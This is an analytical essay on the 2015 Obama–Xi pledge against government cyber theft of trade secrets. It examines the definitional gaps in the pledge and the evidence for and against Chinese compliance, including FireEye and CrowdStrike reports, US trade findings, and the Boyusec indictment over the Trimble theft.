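# Verification and definitional gaps in the 2015 US–China cyber espionage pledge

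## What the two governments promised and what would count as a breach

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither the US nor the Chinese government would hack to steal business secrets in order to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. The pledge covered this kind of spying, called commercial espionage, but did not cover national-security espionage, which states conduct for military, diplomatic or security purposes. The two governments did not set up a verification system to check whether each was keeping the pledge.

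People have disagreed since 2015 about whether China kept its word. Adam Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites data from the security firm FireEye showing a steep fall in Chinese intrusions. Evan Burke's *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (2021) notes that the US government later accused China of a breach. Weighing either claim requires knowing what the two governments promised.

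### The complaints behind the pledge

For years US officials had alleged that hackers working for the Chinese state were taking intellectual property and commercial data worth hundreds of billions of dollars from Western firms. Burke recounts that officials also accused Beijing of sharing what the hackers took with Chinese companies and using it to strengthen its armed forces.

The US government objected to commercial theft, not to spying as such. On September 16, 2015, Obama told the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, that every state gathers intelligence and that the United States expected China to try, but he called stealing trade secrets from companies "an act of aggression that has to stop" (White House, 2015). Few other governments had taken up this distinction. International law did not seriously restrict espionage or distinguish economic from traditional espionage,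 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*. Edward Snowden's leaks of US intelligence documents, which began in 2013, had also given China a rejoinder by revealing that US agencies collected intelligence on foreign companies to inform diplomatic and trade negotiations.

Washington added legal pressure in May 2014, when a federal grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for hacking five companies and a trade union between 2006 and 2014. These were the first US charges against a state actor for this kind of hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people and firms responsible for such thefts. A few weeks before Xi's visit, Fortune (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that the administration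 was debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals. By mid-October the Treasury had not yet used the April order against anyone, according to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015).

### The text and its legal form

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit has four items on cybersecurity. In the first, each government agrees to answer the other's requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity, and to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and stop attacks coming from its territory. The second is the pledge. The third is about promoting international norms of state behavior in cyberspace, with a group of senior experts to discuss them. The fourth creates a hotline and a dialogue between ministers.

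In a one-sentence pledge, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft" of intellectual property, a term that here covers trade secrets and any other business information that a company keeps confidential. The pledge covers only theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The pledge is a political commitment, not a treaty, and the two presidents did not issue a joint statement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015), officials negotiated identical bullet points on cybersecurity, which each government released separately. The Chinese version is item 48 of 49 in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The Council on Foreign Relations' analysis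 described the deal as "not binding international law" and warned that both sides might still "lawyer" the wording to suit themselves. A breach would therefore have political consequences but no legal ones. In the White House transcript *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and that sanctions remained available against individuals and entities.

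Xi put it more loosely at that news conference, saying that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties" and leaving out the part about competitive advantage. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith at first suspected a gap between the two sides, but later concluded in *Correction/Update* (2015) that China had accepted the American formula. Item 48 of the Foreign Ministry's list confirms this, since it includes the full clause.

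The same list contains a second promise that is easy to confuse with the pledge. In item 11, both countries affirm that states "should not" support the misappropriation of intellectual property to benefit "their companies or commercial sectors", whether or not a computer is used. This covers more methods than the pledge does, but "should not" is weaker than the pledge's "will". If a Chinese agency bribed an engineer to carry blueprints out of a factory, it would go against item 11 but would not breach the pledge.

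### Four conditions for a breach

The clause can serve as a test. A government has broken the pledge only if all of the following are true:

1. Someone stole confidential business information by cyber means.
2. A government carried out the theft or knowingly supported it.
3. The intent was to provide a competitive advantage.
4. The advantage was meant for a company or a commercial sector.

Cyber theft breaches the pledge only if a government conducts or knowingly supports it, with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. Other thefts may still be crimes or hostile acts. If a criminal gang hacks a manufacturer and sells the designs to a Chinese rival without any official knowing, Beijing has not broken its promise. Xi raised this problem with Obama, saying that he could not guarantee the behavior of all 1.3 billion people on Chinese soil. Obama accepted that, and asked that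 the state not sponsor such thefts and that it help enforce the law when it learned of them. An army that steals a jet engine design to improve its own fighters also falls outside the pledge, because it is seeking a military advantage. When a government reads a foreign company's email to prepare for trade talks, as the Snowden documents indicated the United States had done, the immediate advantage goes to its negotiators rather than to a firm.

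Under the pledge's wording, whether a theft is a breach depends on its intent. A theft meant to help a steelmaker is a breach even if the steelmaker never profits, and a theft for military purposes does not become one if a civilian firm later finds the material useful. Proof that a company gained may indicate what the thief intended, but does not by itself establish a breach.

The theft itself is the part of a breach most likely to leave a record on the victim's own machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* summarizes what prosecutors alleged about each victim in the 2014 indictment. The charges remain accusations, and the conduct came before the pledge, so it could not have breached it. Prosecutors alleged that a hacker took design specifications for pipes and their supports from Westinghouse, which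 builds nuclear plants, and that hackers took thousands of files on cash flow, production and costs from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld.

Even some of these cases are doubtful, because a network compromise, or successful remote entry, is not in itself a theft of the kind the pledge forbids. According to the summary, a hacker stole login credentials for nearly every employee of the metals company Allegheny Technologies, while the theft from U.S. Steel was of computer names and descriptions. Such material would help an intruder steal business secrets, but the summary lists no stolen business documents for either company.

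The government's role is harder to detect. Investigators can use evidence on a compromised network, such as malicious software and the internet addresses that controlled it, to trace an intrusion to a group of hackers. This is the first step in attribution, which means establishing who carried out an intrusion and who sponsored it. But American servers hold no evidence of an order from a superior officer or of an official's knowledge of what a contractor is doing. "Knowingly support" is the hardest phrase to verify, because it makes a breach depend on what officials knew.

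Network evidence also does not show why the hackers came or for whom. Prosecutors in 2014 had to infer this from the timing of the thefts and from who could use the stolen files. Westinghouse was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company over the construction of power plants when its designs were stolen. SolarWorld lost cost data and confidential messages to its lawyers about a trade case at about the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese manufacturers were selling solar products in America below fair value. These are strong coincidences, but the most direct link in the case was that Unit 61398 had allegedly assigned one of the officers, Huang Zhenyu, to do programming for a Chinese state-owned company, including a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. Anyone trying to prove commercial intent would want evidence of that sort, but it is on the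 Chinese side, and victims could not have found it on their own computers.

### What the dialogue and hotline could do

US Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson were to lead the ministerial dialogue for the United States. In *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, they presented it as "a means of ensuring that these commitments are upheld". The agreed mandate was narrower. Ministers would review "the timeliness and quality of responses" to requests for information and assistance, and the hotline was for escalating problems that arose in answering them. Neither government gained a right to inspect the other's systems, demand data or obtain a ruling on whether a breach had occurred. Each had to cooperate only in ways consistent with its own laws, and to provide updates on investigations only "as appropriate". If a government got a poor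 answer, its only recourse under the procedure was to complain to a minister.

The fact sheet lists the ministries of public security, state security and justice and the state internet office as the Chinese members. It does not list the PLA, which is odd because the United States had indicted PLA officers. Rollins and colleagues reported that some observers worried the agreement might not reflect the PLA's intentions.

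The dialogue produced a fair amount of procedure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) reports that at the opening round in December 2015, the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, and assessed progress on cases the two governments had identified in September. Officials ran a tabletop exercise the following April. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) records that in June the two sides settled the scope and procedures of the hotline and promised to prioritize cooperation against hacking of intellectual property for commercial gain. China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August that the hotline was running.

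The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) reports that in a further round of talks in December 2016, both governments recommitted to the pledge and continued a "Status Report" on cybercrime cases, which they used to evaluate their cooperation. They also recommended meeting once a year instead of the originally planned twice. Guo Shengkun, the senior Chinese official in the talks, credited the dialogue with "tangible results", according to CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016). None of the three published summaries contains a finding on whether either government had kept the pledge.

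The arrangement outlived the Obama administration. In October 2017, Trump administration officials met Guo for a new dialogue that also covered deportations, narcotics and fugitives. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), both sides agreed to keep implementing the 2015 consensus, repeated its central clause almost word for word, kept the hotline and affirmed that the results of the earlier rounds "remain valid". To explain Chinese conduct, Burke later raised the possibility that Xi saw the pledge as a personal understanding with Obama that lapsed when Donald Trump took office. Xi may have thought so privately, but China's representatives renewed the pledge nearly nine months into Trump's term.

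### Requests for help as a test of good faith

Many commentators doubted from the start that the pledge would change anything. Lemos (2015) titled an article *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes*, and Goldsmith (2016) recalled in *China and Cybertheft* having been "very skeptical". The Wall Street Journal's editorial board saw the pledge as another case of China talking eagerly while changing nothing.

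The complaint conflates two problems. The United States could punish a breach under the sanctions order, but it had no agreed way to establish that one had occurred.

Robert Knake, in *Avoiding a Game of He Said, Xi Said in Cyberspace*, thought that the assistance commitments partly supplied a test for a breach. He observed that China usually gave US investigators no help, even with routine matters such as credit card fraud. The likely reason was that if China helped with ordinary crimes but ignored requests that touched on state hackers, its silence would reveal their involvement, so it ignored requests of every kind. Under the new commitments, continuing to ignore all requests would itself break the agreement, and ignoring only some would point to the cases China wanted to hide.

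The argument is clever, and it relies on something the United States could observe without access to Chinese networks, namely whether and when China replied. Knake also saw its weakness. Only the United States would judge the replies, and China could deny having failed to cooperate, whether or not that was true. Knake proposed an independent body, perhaps Interpol, to track requests, settle disputes and publish yearly figures on response times, arrests and prosecutions. It would also make the initial ruling on whether the conduct was a crime in both countries, so that China could not, for example, use the system to remove web pages of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement it bans. The two governments came closest to this with their status report, but they wrote it themselves, without an independent body.

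A good record on assistance would have been weak evidence about commercial espionage, because a government can help catch fraudsters while its spies keep stealing from companies. Much of the dialogue's agenda covered crimes such as child pornography and email fraud, where neither government had much reason to protect the culprits. Requests for assistance also need evidence, and victims did not always want to supply it. Obama complained to the Business Roundtable that companies with problems in China would ask for help but want their names left out for fear of punishment, even though Beijing would stonewall any complaint that lacked facts.

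Even an apparently helpful response could be hard to interpret. The Washington Post reported that China had arrested some hackers shortly before the summit. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the US government did not confirm this. Some outside experts suggested that those arrested had supplied malware to the PLA but were not PLA operators themselves. Such arrests might indicate a crackdown on state hacking, or merely the sacrifice of a few contractors.

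One request for China's help did become public. In September 2017 a US grand jury indicted three Chinese employees of Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, for hacking three corporations. The US Department of Justice alleged that they had stolen trade secrets from one victim between December 2015 and March 2016, after the pledge. A department spokesperson told CyberScoop (*DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*) that the department had asked China at the October 2017 dialogue to help investigate and stop the company, and had "received no meaningful response". Prosecutors unsealed the charges in November.

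By Knake's reasoning, this counts against China, and it probably should count a little. But the account comes from one side, and the wait was less than two months. Knake's article cites a presidential review that found the United States took an average of ten months to fulfill a legitimate foreign request. The indictment did not allege that the hackers worked for the Chinese government, but analysts at the security firm Recorded Future believed they worked for the Ministry of State Security, one of the agencies represented in the 2015 dialogue. If so, the United States had asked for help from the government that employed the hackers. The missing reply could not establish that, because a government that habitually ignores foreign police would not have replied even if it had no spies to protect.

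## Finding intrusions and tracing them to the Chinese government

The United States could look for Chinese hackers on American networks whether or not Beijing answered its requests. US intelligence agencies gathered their own evidence and kept most of it secret. Private security firms gathered threat intelligence (information on hacking groups) from customers' networks and investigations of break-ins, and published some of it.

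Officials sometimes vouched for what a firm had published. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of corporate theft to the PLA's Unit 61398. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, called the findings "essentially correct", according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). Outsiders learned from her statement that the secret evidence supported Mandiant's findings, but they could not check it. Secret evidence did not always settle the matter for officials either. The national security blog emptywheel, in *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof…* (2015), pointed out that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had not claimed full attribution even for the hack of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records.

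### Four kinds of evidence for attribution

FireEye's analysts wrote that they never get a "smoking gun" and instead build up four kinds of evidence over time.

Investigators first look at the scale and skill of an operation to judge what sort of group would have the people, money and time to run it. A campaign lasting years against many companies suggests a rich backer. But Chinese hackers include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and a well-funded contractor can look much like an army unit. FireEye says that during territorial disputes, the volunteers' targets can be indistinguishable from the government's.

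Tools and methods are a second kind of evidence. Unusual malware can link separate break-ins to one group, but this stops working if the group sells or changes its tools, or if others copy them. In late 2014, one Chinese group developed replacements after a public report exposed a tool it had relied on since 2009. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China’s Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) cites experts who thought Chinese hackers had turned to generic tools, which leave few unique traces. Even when malware does link break-ins to one another, tying them to a government requires other evidence.

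Analysts also look for small mistakes by hackers, using clues such as the language settings in malware, the hours when the hackers are active, file paths left in the code, and the location of their servers. Hackers can plant such clues to frame someone else, which is known as a false flag. FireEye thinks that human error often gives a false flag away, though nobody can count the ones that succeeded. Some genuine clues are also weak. Beijing shares a time zone with Taipei and Singapore, so active hours can't distinguish between them. Server locations can mislead too, since one group that FireEye tracked broke into American servers, presumably to use them for attacks on other countries.

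Finally, analysts infer a motive from the victims, the data the hackers go after and the subjects of their phishing emails. This can make judgments about the pledge circular. If analysts attribute a break-in to the Chinese state partly because the victim is in an industry that Beijing wants to build up, they cannot then use the attribution as independent evidence that Beijing wanted industrial secrets.

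The four kinds of evidence are more convincing together, since a wrong attribution would require several errors that all implicated the same culprit. But they are better at showing that hackers work from China than that the government sponsors them. FireEye had "strong indications" that the groups it studied were in China or supported Chinese interests, but it doubted that the state directed or supported them all to the same degree.

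### FireEye's count of network compromises

FireEye published its study in June 2016, nine months after the pledge. It reviewed 72 suspected China-based groups and counted 262 network compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were on US organizations' networks. The other 80 were in 25 countries and territories, including China, where a group had stolen information from a private conglomerate.

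The number of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the pledge. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity. FireEye concluded that the pledge was "one point amongst dramatic changes".

The pledge cannot have caused a fall in hacking that started a year earlier. It may have prolonged the fall or made it steeper, but showing that would require knowing how far hacking would have fallen without it. The fall had many other causes. Xi was centralizing the military's hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Public reports had exposed Chinese operations. The United States indicted the five PLA officers in May 2014, just as the decline was starting, and in August it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of data on American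 military aircraft. American pressure may well have produced both the decline and the pledge.

FireEye's count also doesn't match what the pledge forbids, because it includes break-ins at public bodies as well as companies, whether or not anything was stolen. FireEye did not publish separate trends for commercial and national-security espionage, so commercial theft could have fallen either more or less than the total.

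FireEye also found that 13 groups had compromised corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Most of the ten entries in its list of these intrusions describe preparations. At a US aerospace company, the hackers installed a backdoor, a hidden way back in, and collected passwords. Three groups entered four firms in the semiconductor business, but FireEye saw no data theft there. At a US technology company, a group gathered data on navigation software into compressed files, "likely in preparation" for removing it. The list shows that Chinese groups were still breaking into companies, but no entry describes business documents leaving a network, so it contains no confirmed theft of the kind the pledge prohibits.

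A falling count can mean that hackers did less or that they hid better, and there is some evidence that they hid better. FireEye itself called the remaining threat "more focused, calculated", and the group that replaced its exposed tools added features to evade detection. *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches*, from CrowdStrike, another security firm, describes a similar change in Chinese intrusions by late 2017. Meyers (2024), testifying to the Senate for CrowdStrike, described a shift from military units to contractors affiliated with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main foreign intelligence organization. If new contractors took over the work with new tools, a firm watching the old groups could have missed their intrusions.

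But some of FireEye's examples are hard to explain by better hiding. One group kept the same tools and servers from mid-2014 to June 2016 while it broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. Another apparently stopped attacking American organizations, but FireEye could still see it compromising victims in Taiwan, India and Japan, which looks like a real change of targets. The decline in detected intrusions was probably a mixture of less hacking and better hiding, but the proportions cannot be worked out from the published figures.

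FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw through investigations for clients, monitoring of their networks and data from its security products. It acknowledged that its view varied by region with its customer base, but thought the result was reasonably representative. About 70 percent of the compromises were on US networks, which may reflect who bought FireEye's services as much as whom Chinese hackers preferred to attack. A biased sample can still show a trend if the bias stays constant, but FireEye did not publish how many networks it watched each month, so readers cannot tell whether intrusions per customer fell faster or slower than the total.

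Security firms also make money from fear of hackers. On the day of the pledge, CrowdStrike's *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement* (2015) urged companies to "trust, but verify" and advertised the firm's "first hand visibility" into Chinese military and intelligence teams. The same web page offers a free trial of CrowdStrike's software. This is a reason to be a little more skeptical of alarming reports than of reassuring ones. FireEye's main finding, that Chinese intrusions were falling, would not obviously help it sell security products.

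### CrowdStrike's report of intrusions after the pledge

CrowdStrike accused China within a month of the pledge. In *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*, Menn (2015) reported that the firm's software had detected and rebuffed hackers associated with the Chinese government at five technology and two pharmaceutical companies. The attacks began on September 26, the day after the pledge.

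emptywheel quotes CrowdStrike's announcement at length. The firm argued that the main benefit of hacking these companies would be the theft of intellectual property and trade secrets, not traditional intelligence. It added that the hackers had seen no need to change their usual methods or servers, a detail that makes the attribution easier to believe. According to Fortune (2015), CrowdStrike traced the attempts to the Chinese government "with a high degree of confidence", though emptywheel noted that its chief technology officer had sounded less sure in an interview.

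CrowdStrike had blocked the hackers before they took any data, so there was no completed theft under the pledge's four conditions, and the firm had inferred the hackers' purpose from the victims' industries. emptywheel argued that the 11 attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline could not prove a breach of the pledge, since governments have many security reasons to hack technology companies. Carr (2015), in *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, complained that the firm had stirred up a controversy about a government that "may very well be keeping its word".

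The critics were right that this was not proof, but it was still evidence, because it suggested that nobody had called these hackers off. On September 26, orders to stop might not yet have reached everyone, but that explanation is less convincing for attempts made weeks later.

CrowdStrike's report is compatible with FireEye's, even though news coverage of the two left opposite impressions. FireEye counted successful intrusions, so its figures would not include attempts that security software blocked. The decline it reported could therefore reflect better defenses as well as fewer attacks.

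### The US finding that hacking continued

In August 2017 President Trump directed the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy, to consider investigating China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The resulting report, in March 2018, found that China conducted and supported intrusions into US companies' networks to obtain trade secrets. The trade representative's office relied on public material, which it acknowledged covered only a fraction of the activity.

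The March report also appears to misdate FireEye's 262 compromises. Page 169 places them between late 2015 and mid-2016, but 262 is the total from FireEye's monthly chart, which starts in February 2013 and covers nearly three and a half years. The dates may come from FireEye's separate list of ten corporate intrusions, which does cover late 2015 to mid-2016. Anyone relying on page 169 would think FireEye had found 262 Chinese break-ins around and after the pledge, when most of the period it studied came before.

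The error does not overturn the finding, which the Office of the United States Trade Representative repeated in its November update. The office wrote that China "shows no sign of ceasing" its thefts, and that they had become more frequent and sophisticated since March. It again used public material, but also consulted other agencies. CrowdStrike had observed Chinese state hacking increase in pace and volume, and FireEye had seen inactive groups start up again. Carbon Black reported a sharp rise in attacks on manufacturers. In a survey by the firm, 68 percent of incident responders thought China was the source of the attacks they saw, though this measures professional opinion rather than the attacks themselves.

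Attorney General Jeff Sessions said of the pledge on November 1, 2018, "Obviously, that commitment has not been kept." A week later, Robert Joyce of the National Security Agency described a resurgence of hacking and attempts to steal intellectual property by people based in China and "sometimes" by the government. Joyce's position gave him access to secret intelligence, so his statement deserves some weight. Unlike Sessions, he also distinguished hackers based in China from those working for its government.

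Much of the update's evidence comes from a few security firms, some of them quoted from the same newspaper article, so it is less varied than the number of citations suggests. The update also describes an October 2018 indictment in which prosecutors did allege direct state control, saying that Chinese intelligence officers used hackers and company insiders to steal data on a jet engine for commercial airliners. The update presents this as "ongoing" espionage, but prosecutors dated the conspiracy from January 2010 to May 2015, before the pledge. The office also had a reason to present the case strongly, because it was defending tariffs it had already imposed on about $250 billion of Chinese goods.

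Similar accusations have continued. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that hackers linked to China targeted technology more than any other industry.

### The Trimble theft and "knowingly support"

The case against Boyusec, the Guangzhou security company whose employees US prosecutors charged in 2017, fits the pledge's wording more closely because it includes a completed theft. The U.S. District Court's *Indictment* (2017) names three corporate victims but places only one of the thefts after September 2015. The hackers allegedly read emails from Moody's Analytics in 2013 and 2014, and took about 407 gigabytes of data from Siemens between June and August 2015.

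The third victim was Trimble, a California company that makes satellite positioning technology. It had spent about three years and millions of dollars on a product that would let phones and tablets determine their location to within a few centimeters. The product was intended for customers in construction, land surveying and farming, and the grand jury stated that the project had "no military applications".

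On January 11, 2016, Wu Yingzhuo, one of Boyusec's founders, allegedly used stolen credentials to take a 252-megabyte archive from Trimble's network. It held hundreds of files, including production costs, a release timetable, market research and a design for the receiver. The next day an accomplice took another 23 megabytes of test data. The 275 megabytes were far less than the amount stolen from Siemens, but prosecutors said the files would have helped a competitor build and sell a similar product without paying for the research.

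If the allegations are true, someone hacked after the pledge to steal trade secrets that were useful to a commercial rival. The remaining question is whether the Chinese government carried out the theft or knowingly supported it.

The indictment names no Chinese ministry or official, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* also does not mention any government role. Prosecutors charged the defendants with conspiring to steal trade secrets for the economic benefit of "someone other than the owner", who need not be a government. US law has a separate offense, economic espionage, for thefts meant to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had used it against the PLA officers in 2014 but did not use it here.

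The evidence linking Boyusec to the state comes from outside the case. In May 2017 Intrusion Truth connected Boyusec to a hacking group known as APT3, after finding that internet domains used by one of the group's tools led back to two Boyusec shareholders. CERT-EU (2019), the European Union institutions' cybersecurity team, describes Intrusion Truth as an anonymous entity. Recorded Future then looked into the two partners named on Boyusec's website, the telecommunications company Huawei and a security evaluation center in Guangdong. The center was a branch of a national body that, according to academic research, the MSS runs, and Boyusec's job advertisements mentioned a joint laboratory with the center. Recorded Future concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that Boyusec worked for the MSS.

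The indictment partly supports this chain. It mentions the two partners without naming Huawei or the center, and it calls the hackers' malware "UPS", which security firms also use as a name for APT3. Zettl-Schabath, Butz and Borrett (2023) still describe Boyusec as a front for the MSS, citing the attributions published in 2017.

Boyusec therefore probably worked for Chinese state security, but this does not show that the ministry ordered the Trimble theft or knew about it. Contractors can have other customers. In 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice accused two hackers of working both for their own gain and with the ministry's help. The Record reported that in a case announced in March 2025, prosecutors said hackers had sold stolen data to various customers, only some of whom had connections to the Chinese government and military. The public evidence does not show whether Boyusec robbed Trimble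 on the ministry's orders, for itself with the ministry's knowledge, or for itself without the ministry's knowledge. The government might well have broken the pledge in the first two cases, but not in the third.

Evidence of who wanted Trimble's files is most likely to come from inside China. The 2025 charges also covered people who worked for I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. A large leak of the company's documents had already revealed its clients and targets, according to Axios' *U.S. indicts Chinese hackers in sweeping cyber espionage case* (2025). No comparable leak about Boyusec has shown who wanted the files.

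### China's denials

The Chinese government has denied the accusations throughout. According to CrowdStrike's *Putter Panda*, it called the claims in the 2014 indictment "absurd" and based on "fabricated facts". CrowdStrike noted that two days before the 2015 pledge, Xi was quoted as saying that the government "does not engage in theft of commercial secrets in any form". When the trade investigation opened in 2017, the Commerce Ministry called it "irresponsible" and "not objective". According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the government published a 71-page white paper in September 2018 that dismissed the findings and denounced American "trade bullyism".

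Chinese officials also demanded better evidence. After Mandiant's report in 2013, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Hong Lei said that "unfounded accusations based on preliminary results" were irresponsible and unprofessional. The denials carry little information, because a government that was stealing trade secrets would deny it too. The complaint about evidence has more substance. Mandiant had published a detailed case, but Sessions and Joyce offered conclusions that outsiders could not check, and prosecutors in the Trimble case did not accuse the Chinese state. The United States could have released more of its intelligence, but it would have risked showing Chinese hackers how it had caught them. It could not send inspectors to Guangzhou, as some arms-control treaties would allow for a suspected weapons site.

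## Deciding whether a theft was commercial or for national security

Even if investigators had traced the Trimble theft to an officer of the Ministry of State Security, they would still have had to show why the officer wanted the files. Hackers who copy the design of a satellite receiver breach the pledge if they mean to help a Chinese manufacturer sell one, but not if they mean to help the Chinese navy aim its missiles, and the hackers, victim and file could be the same in both cases. The motive was comparatively easy to judge in the Trimble case because the indictment described a product with no military use.

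### The American distinction

The test of purpose came from American policy. In January 2014, twenty months before the pledge, Obama set rules for signals intelligence, the interception of communications and electronic data. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), or Presidential Policy Directive 28, allows US agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners, not to give American companies or business sectors a competitive advantage.

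The directive therefore doesn't put any kind of file off limits. An American agency could take a turbine design from a foreign firm to find out how fast a rival's warships can sail, but not to help an American turbine maker.

Under a footnote to the ban, looking for trade violations, sanctions violations or "government influence or direction" does not count as seeking a competitive advantage. An agency could therefore read a Chinese steelmaker's accounts, find illegal subsidies and prompt Washington to impose tariffs without breaking the rule, even though American steelmakers would gain. *NSA Spying and Economic Policy* (2014), a post on a trade-law blog, interpreted the rule as a promise not to help American companies compete that left room for other spying. The pledge has no such footnote, so its text doesn't show whether China accepted this exception.

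President Joe Biden withdrew part of the directive in October 2022, but the White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) kept the ban on collecting trade secrets for competitive advantage.

China could not easily check American compliance either. US agencies review their own intelligence priorities, and the directive has a classified annex. A Chinese official who suspected an American agency of helping an American company would also have to prove the agency's motive from outside it.

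### Whether Beijing accepted the distinction

Beijing accepted the pledge's wording. The Foreign Ministry published the full clause, and in November 2015 G20 leaders, including Xi, endorsed nearly the same language. It is less clear that Chinese officials accepted the underlying distinction between commercial and security spying. Xi had denied that China stole commercial secrets "in any form" and, standing beside Obama, left out the part about competitive advantage. He did not say in either statement where he thought commercial spying ended and security work began.

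Before the pledge, Chinese state media had shown little interest in the American distinction between commercial and national security spying. FireEye quotes a 2014 editorial in the state-run *Global Times* that cited Snowden's leaks as proof of American "hypocrisy and arrogance". The quoted passage treats American hacking as one weapon and doesn't separate commercial spying from other kinds. However, an editorial is weak evidence of what Xi agreed to a year later.

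In *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation* (2015), Peter Mattis, a China analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, called the distinction between commercial and national security theft a "nearly unique U.S. understanding" and doubted that it suited Beijing. He argued that China sees its commercial, economic and security activities in cyberspace as parts of the same national power. In his account, China's large system for collecting foreign scientific and industrial information exists to promote national development, not to help companies compete. Mattis was an American describing Chinese thinking and did not quote Chinese officials.

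The pledge covers advantages for "commercial sectors" as well as companies, so stealing a chip design to build up the Chinese chip industry as a whole would be a breach. If Mattis was right, a Chinese official who stole the design could sincerely deny trying to help any particular company, but that would not be a good defense under the pledge.

### Files with both military and commercial uses

FireEye's analysts wrote that they could usually tell traditional espionage from corporate theft by looking at the targets and the data. Some of their cases look fairly clear. At a European consulting company, for example, hackers prepared to remove files about technology used in US military projects. But the analysts also frequently saw hackers go after data that could serve military, security and economic ends equally well.

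In one example, a group entered an American software company's network in December 2012, came back in 2014 to package data on navigation projects, and returned in early 2016 to view files on the same project. The intended user could have been a missile designer or a maker of car navigation systems. FireEye concluded that such spying was hard to classify "without visibility into the data's end use".

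That visibility would require looking inside Chinese companies and laboratories. Mattis thought that the United States would almost certainly have to break into Chinese corporate networks or intercept companies' communications. Beijing would then have to trust Washington not to pass the information to American competitors. Directive 28 would probably allow the spying, since its footnote permits agencies to look for government direction of companies, but checking China's compliance this way would involve the United States itself taking foreign business secrets.

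Even knowing how the stolen files were used might not show whether the theft was commercial or for national security. If a missile laboratory got the files in 2016 and a car company got them in 2019, the second transfer could have been planned from the start or decided on later.

The pledge also doesn't specify how important the commercial motive must be. Read plainly, it covers any theft intended to help companies compete, even if the thieves also had a military aim, because the clause has no word such as "solely" or "primarily". Directive 28's wording is stricter, since it allows the collection of trade secrets "only" for national security. An accused government would still have an incentive to argue that its main purpose was military, and the pledge gave nobody the authority to decide.

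This problem often arises with state-owned companies. The pledge makes no exception for them, so stealing to help one beat its foreign rivals is a breach. But suppose a state-owned manufacturer builds both fighters and airliners. It may use a stolen design to build a better engine for the air force and use the same design in a civilian engine. The officials who ordered the theft may have wanted both results, or may never have thought about them separately.

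The distinction is also hard to draw for American defense suppliers. Mattis noted that US defense companies, which receive government support, increasingly compete abroad, sometimes against Chinese firms. Beijing could therefore see intelligence that Washington considered military as help for an American exporter.

US accusations have also mixed commercial and national security purposes. In a March 2018 memorandum (Federal Register, 2018), President Trump said the thefts supported China's "science and technology advancement, military modernization, and economic development".

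### APT10's mixed targets

Knowing who the hackers are isn't enough to decide whether a theft was commercial or for national security, as the group that security firms call APT10 shows. PwC UK and BAE Systems' *Operation Cloud Hopper* describes how the group broke into managed service providers, companies that run other organizations' computer systems remotely. From there it could reach the providers' clients and move stolen data out through the providers' networks, which made the theft harder for the clients to notice.

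APT10 had mainly targeted governments and US defense contractors, but by 2016 it was going after many industries at once. It also targeted diplomatic and political organizations in response to international tensions. In an April 2017 post covered by SC World's *APT10 exposed new toolset in recent campaigns*, FireEye's analysts judged that the group served Chinese national security goals and also helped Chinese companies.

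In December 2018 US prosecutors announced charges against two alleged members. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018) alleges that they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted "in association with" the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors had alleged state involvement less directly in the case against Boyusec.

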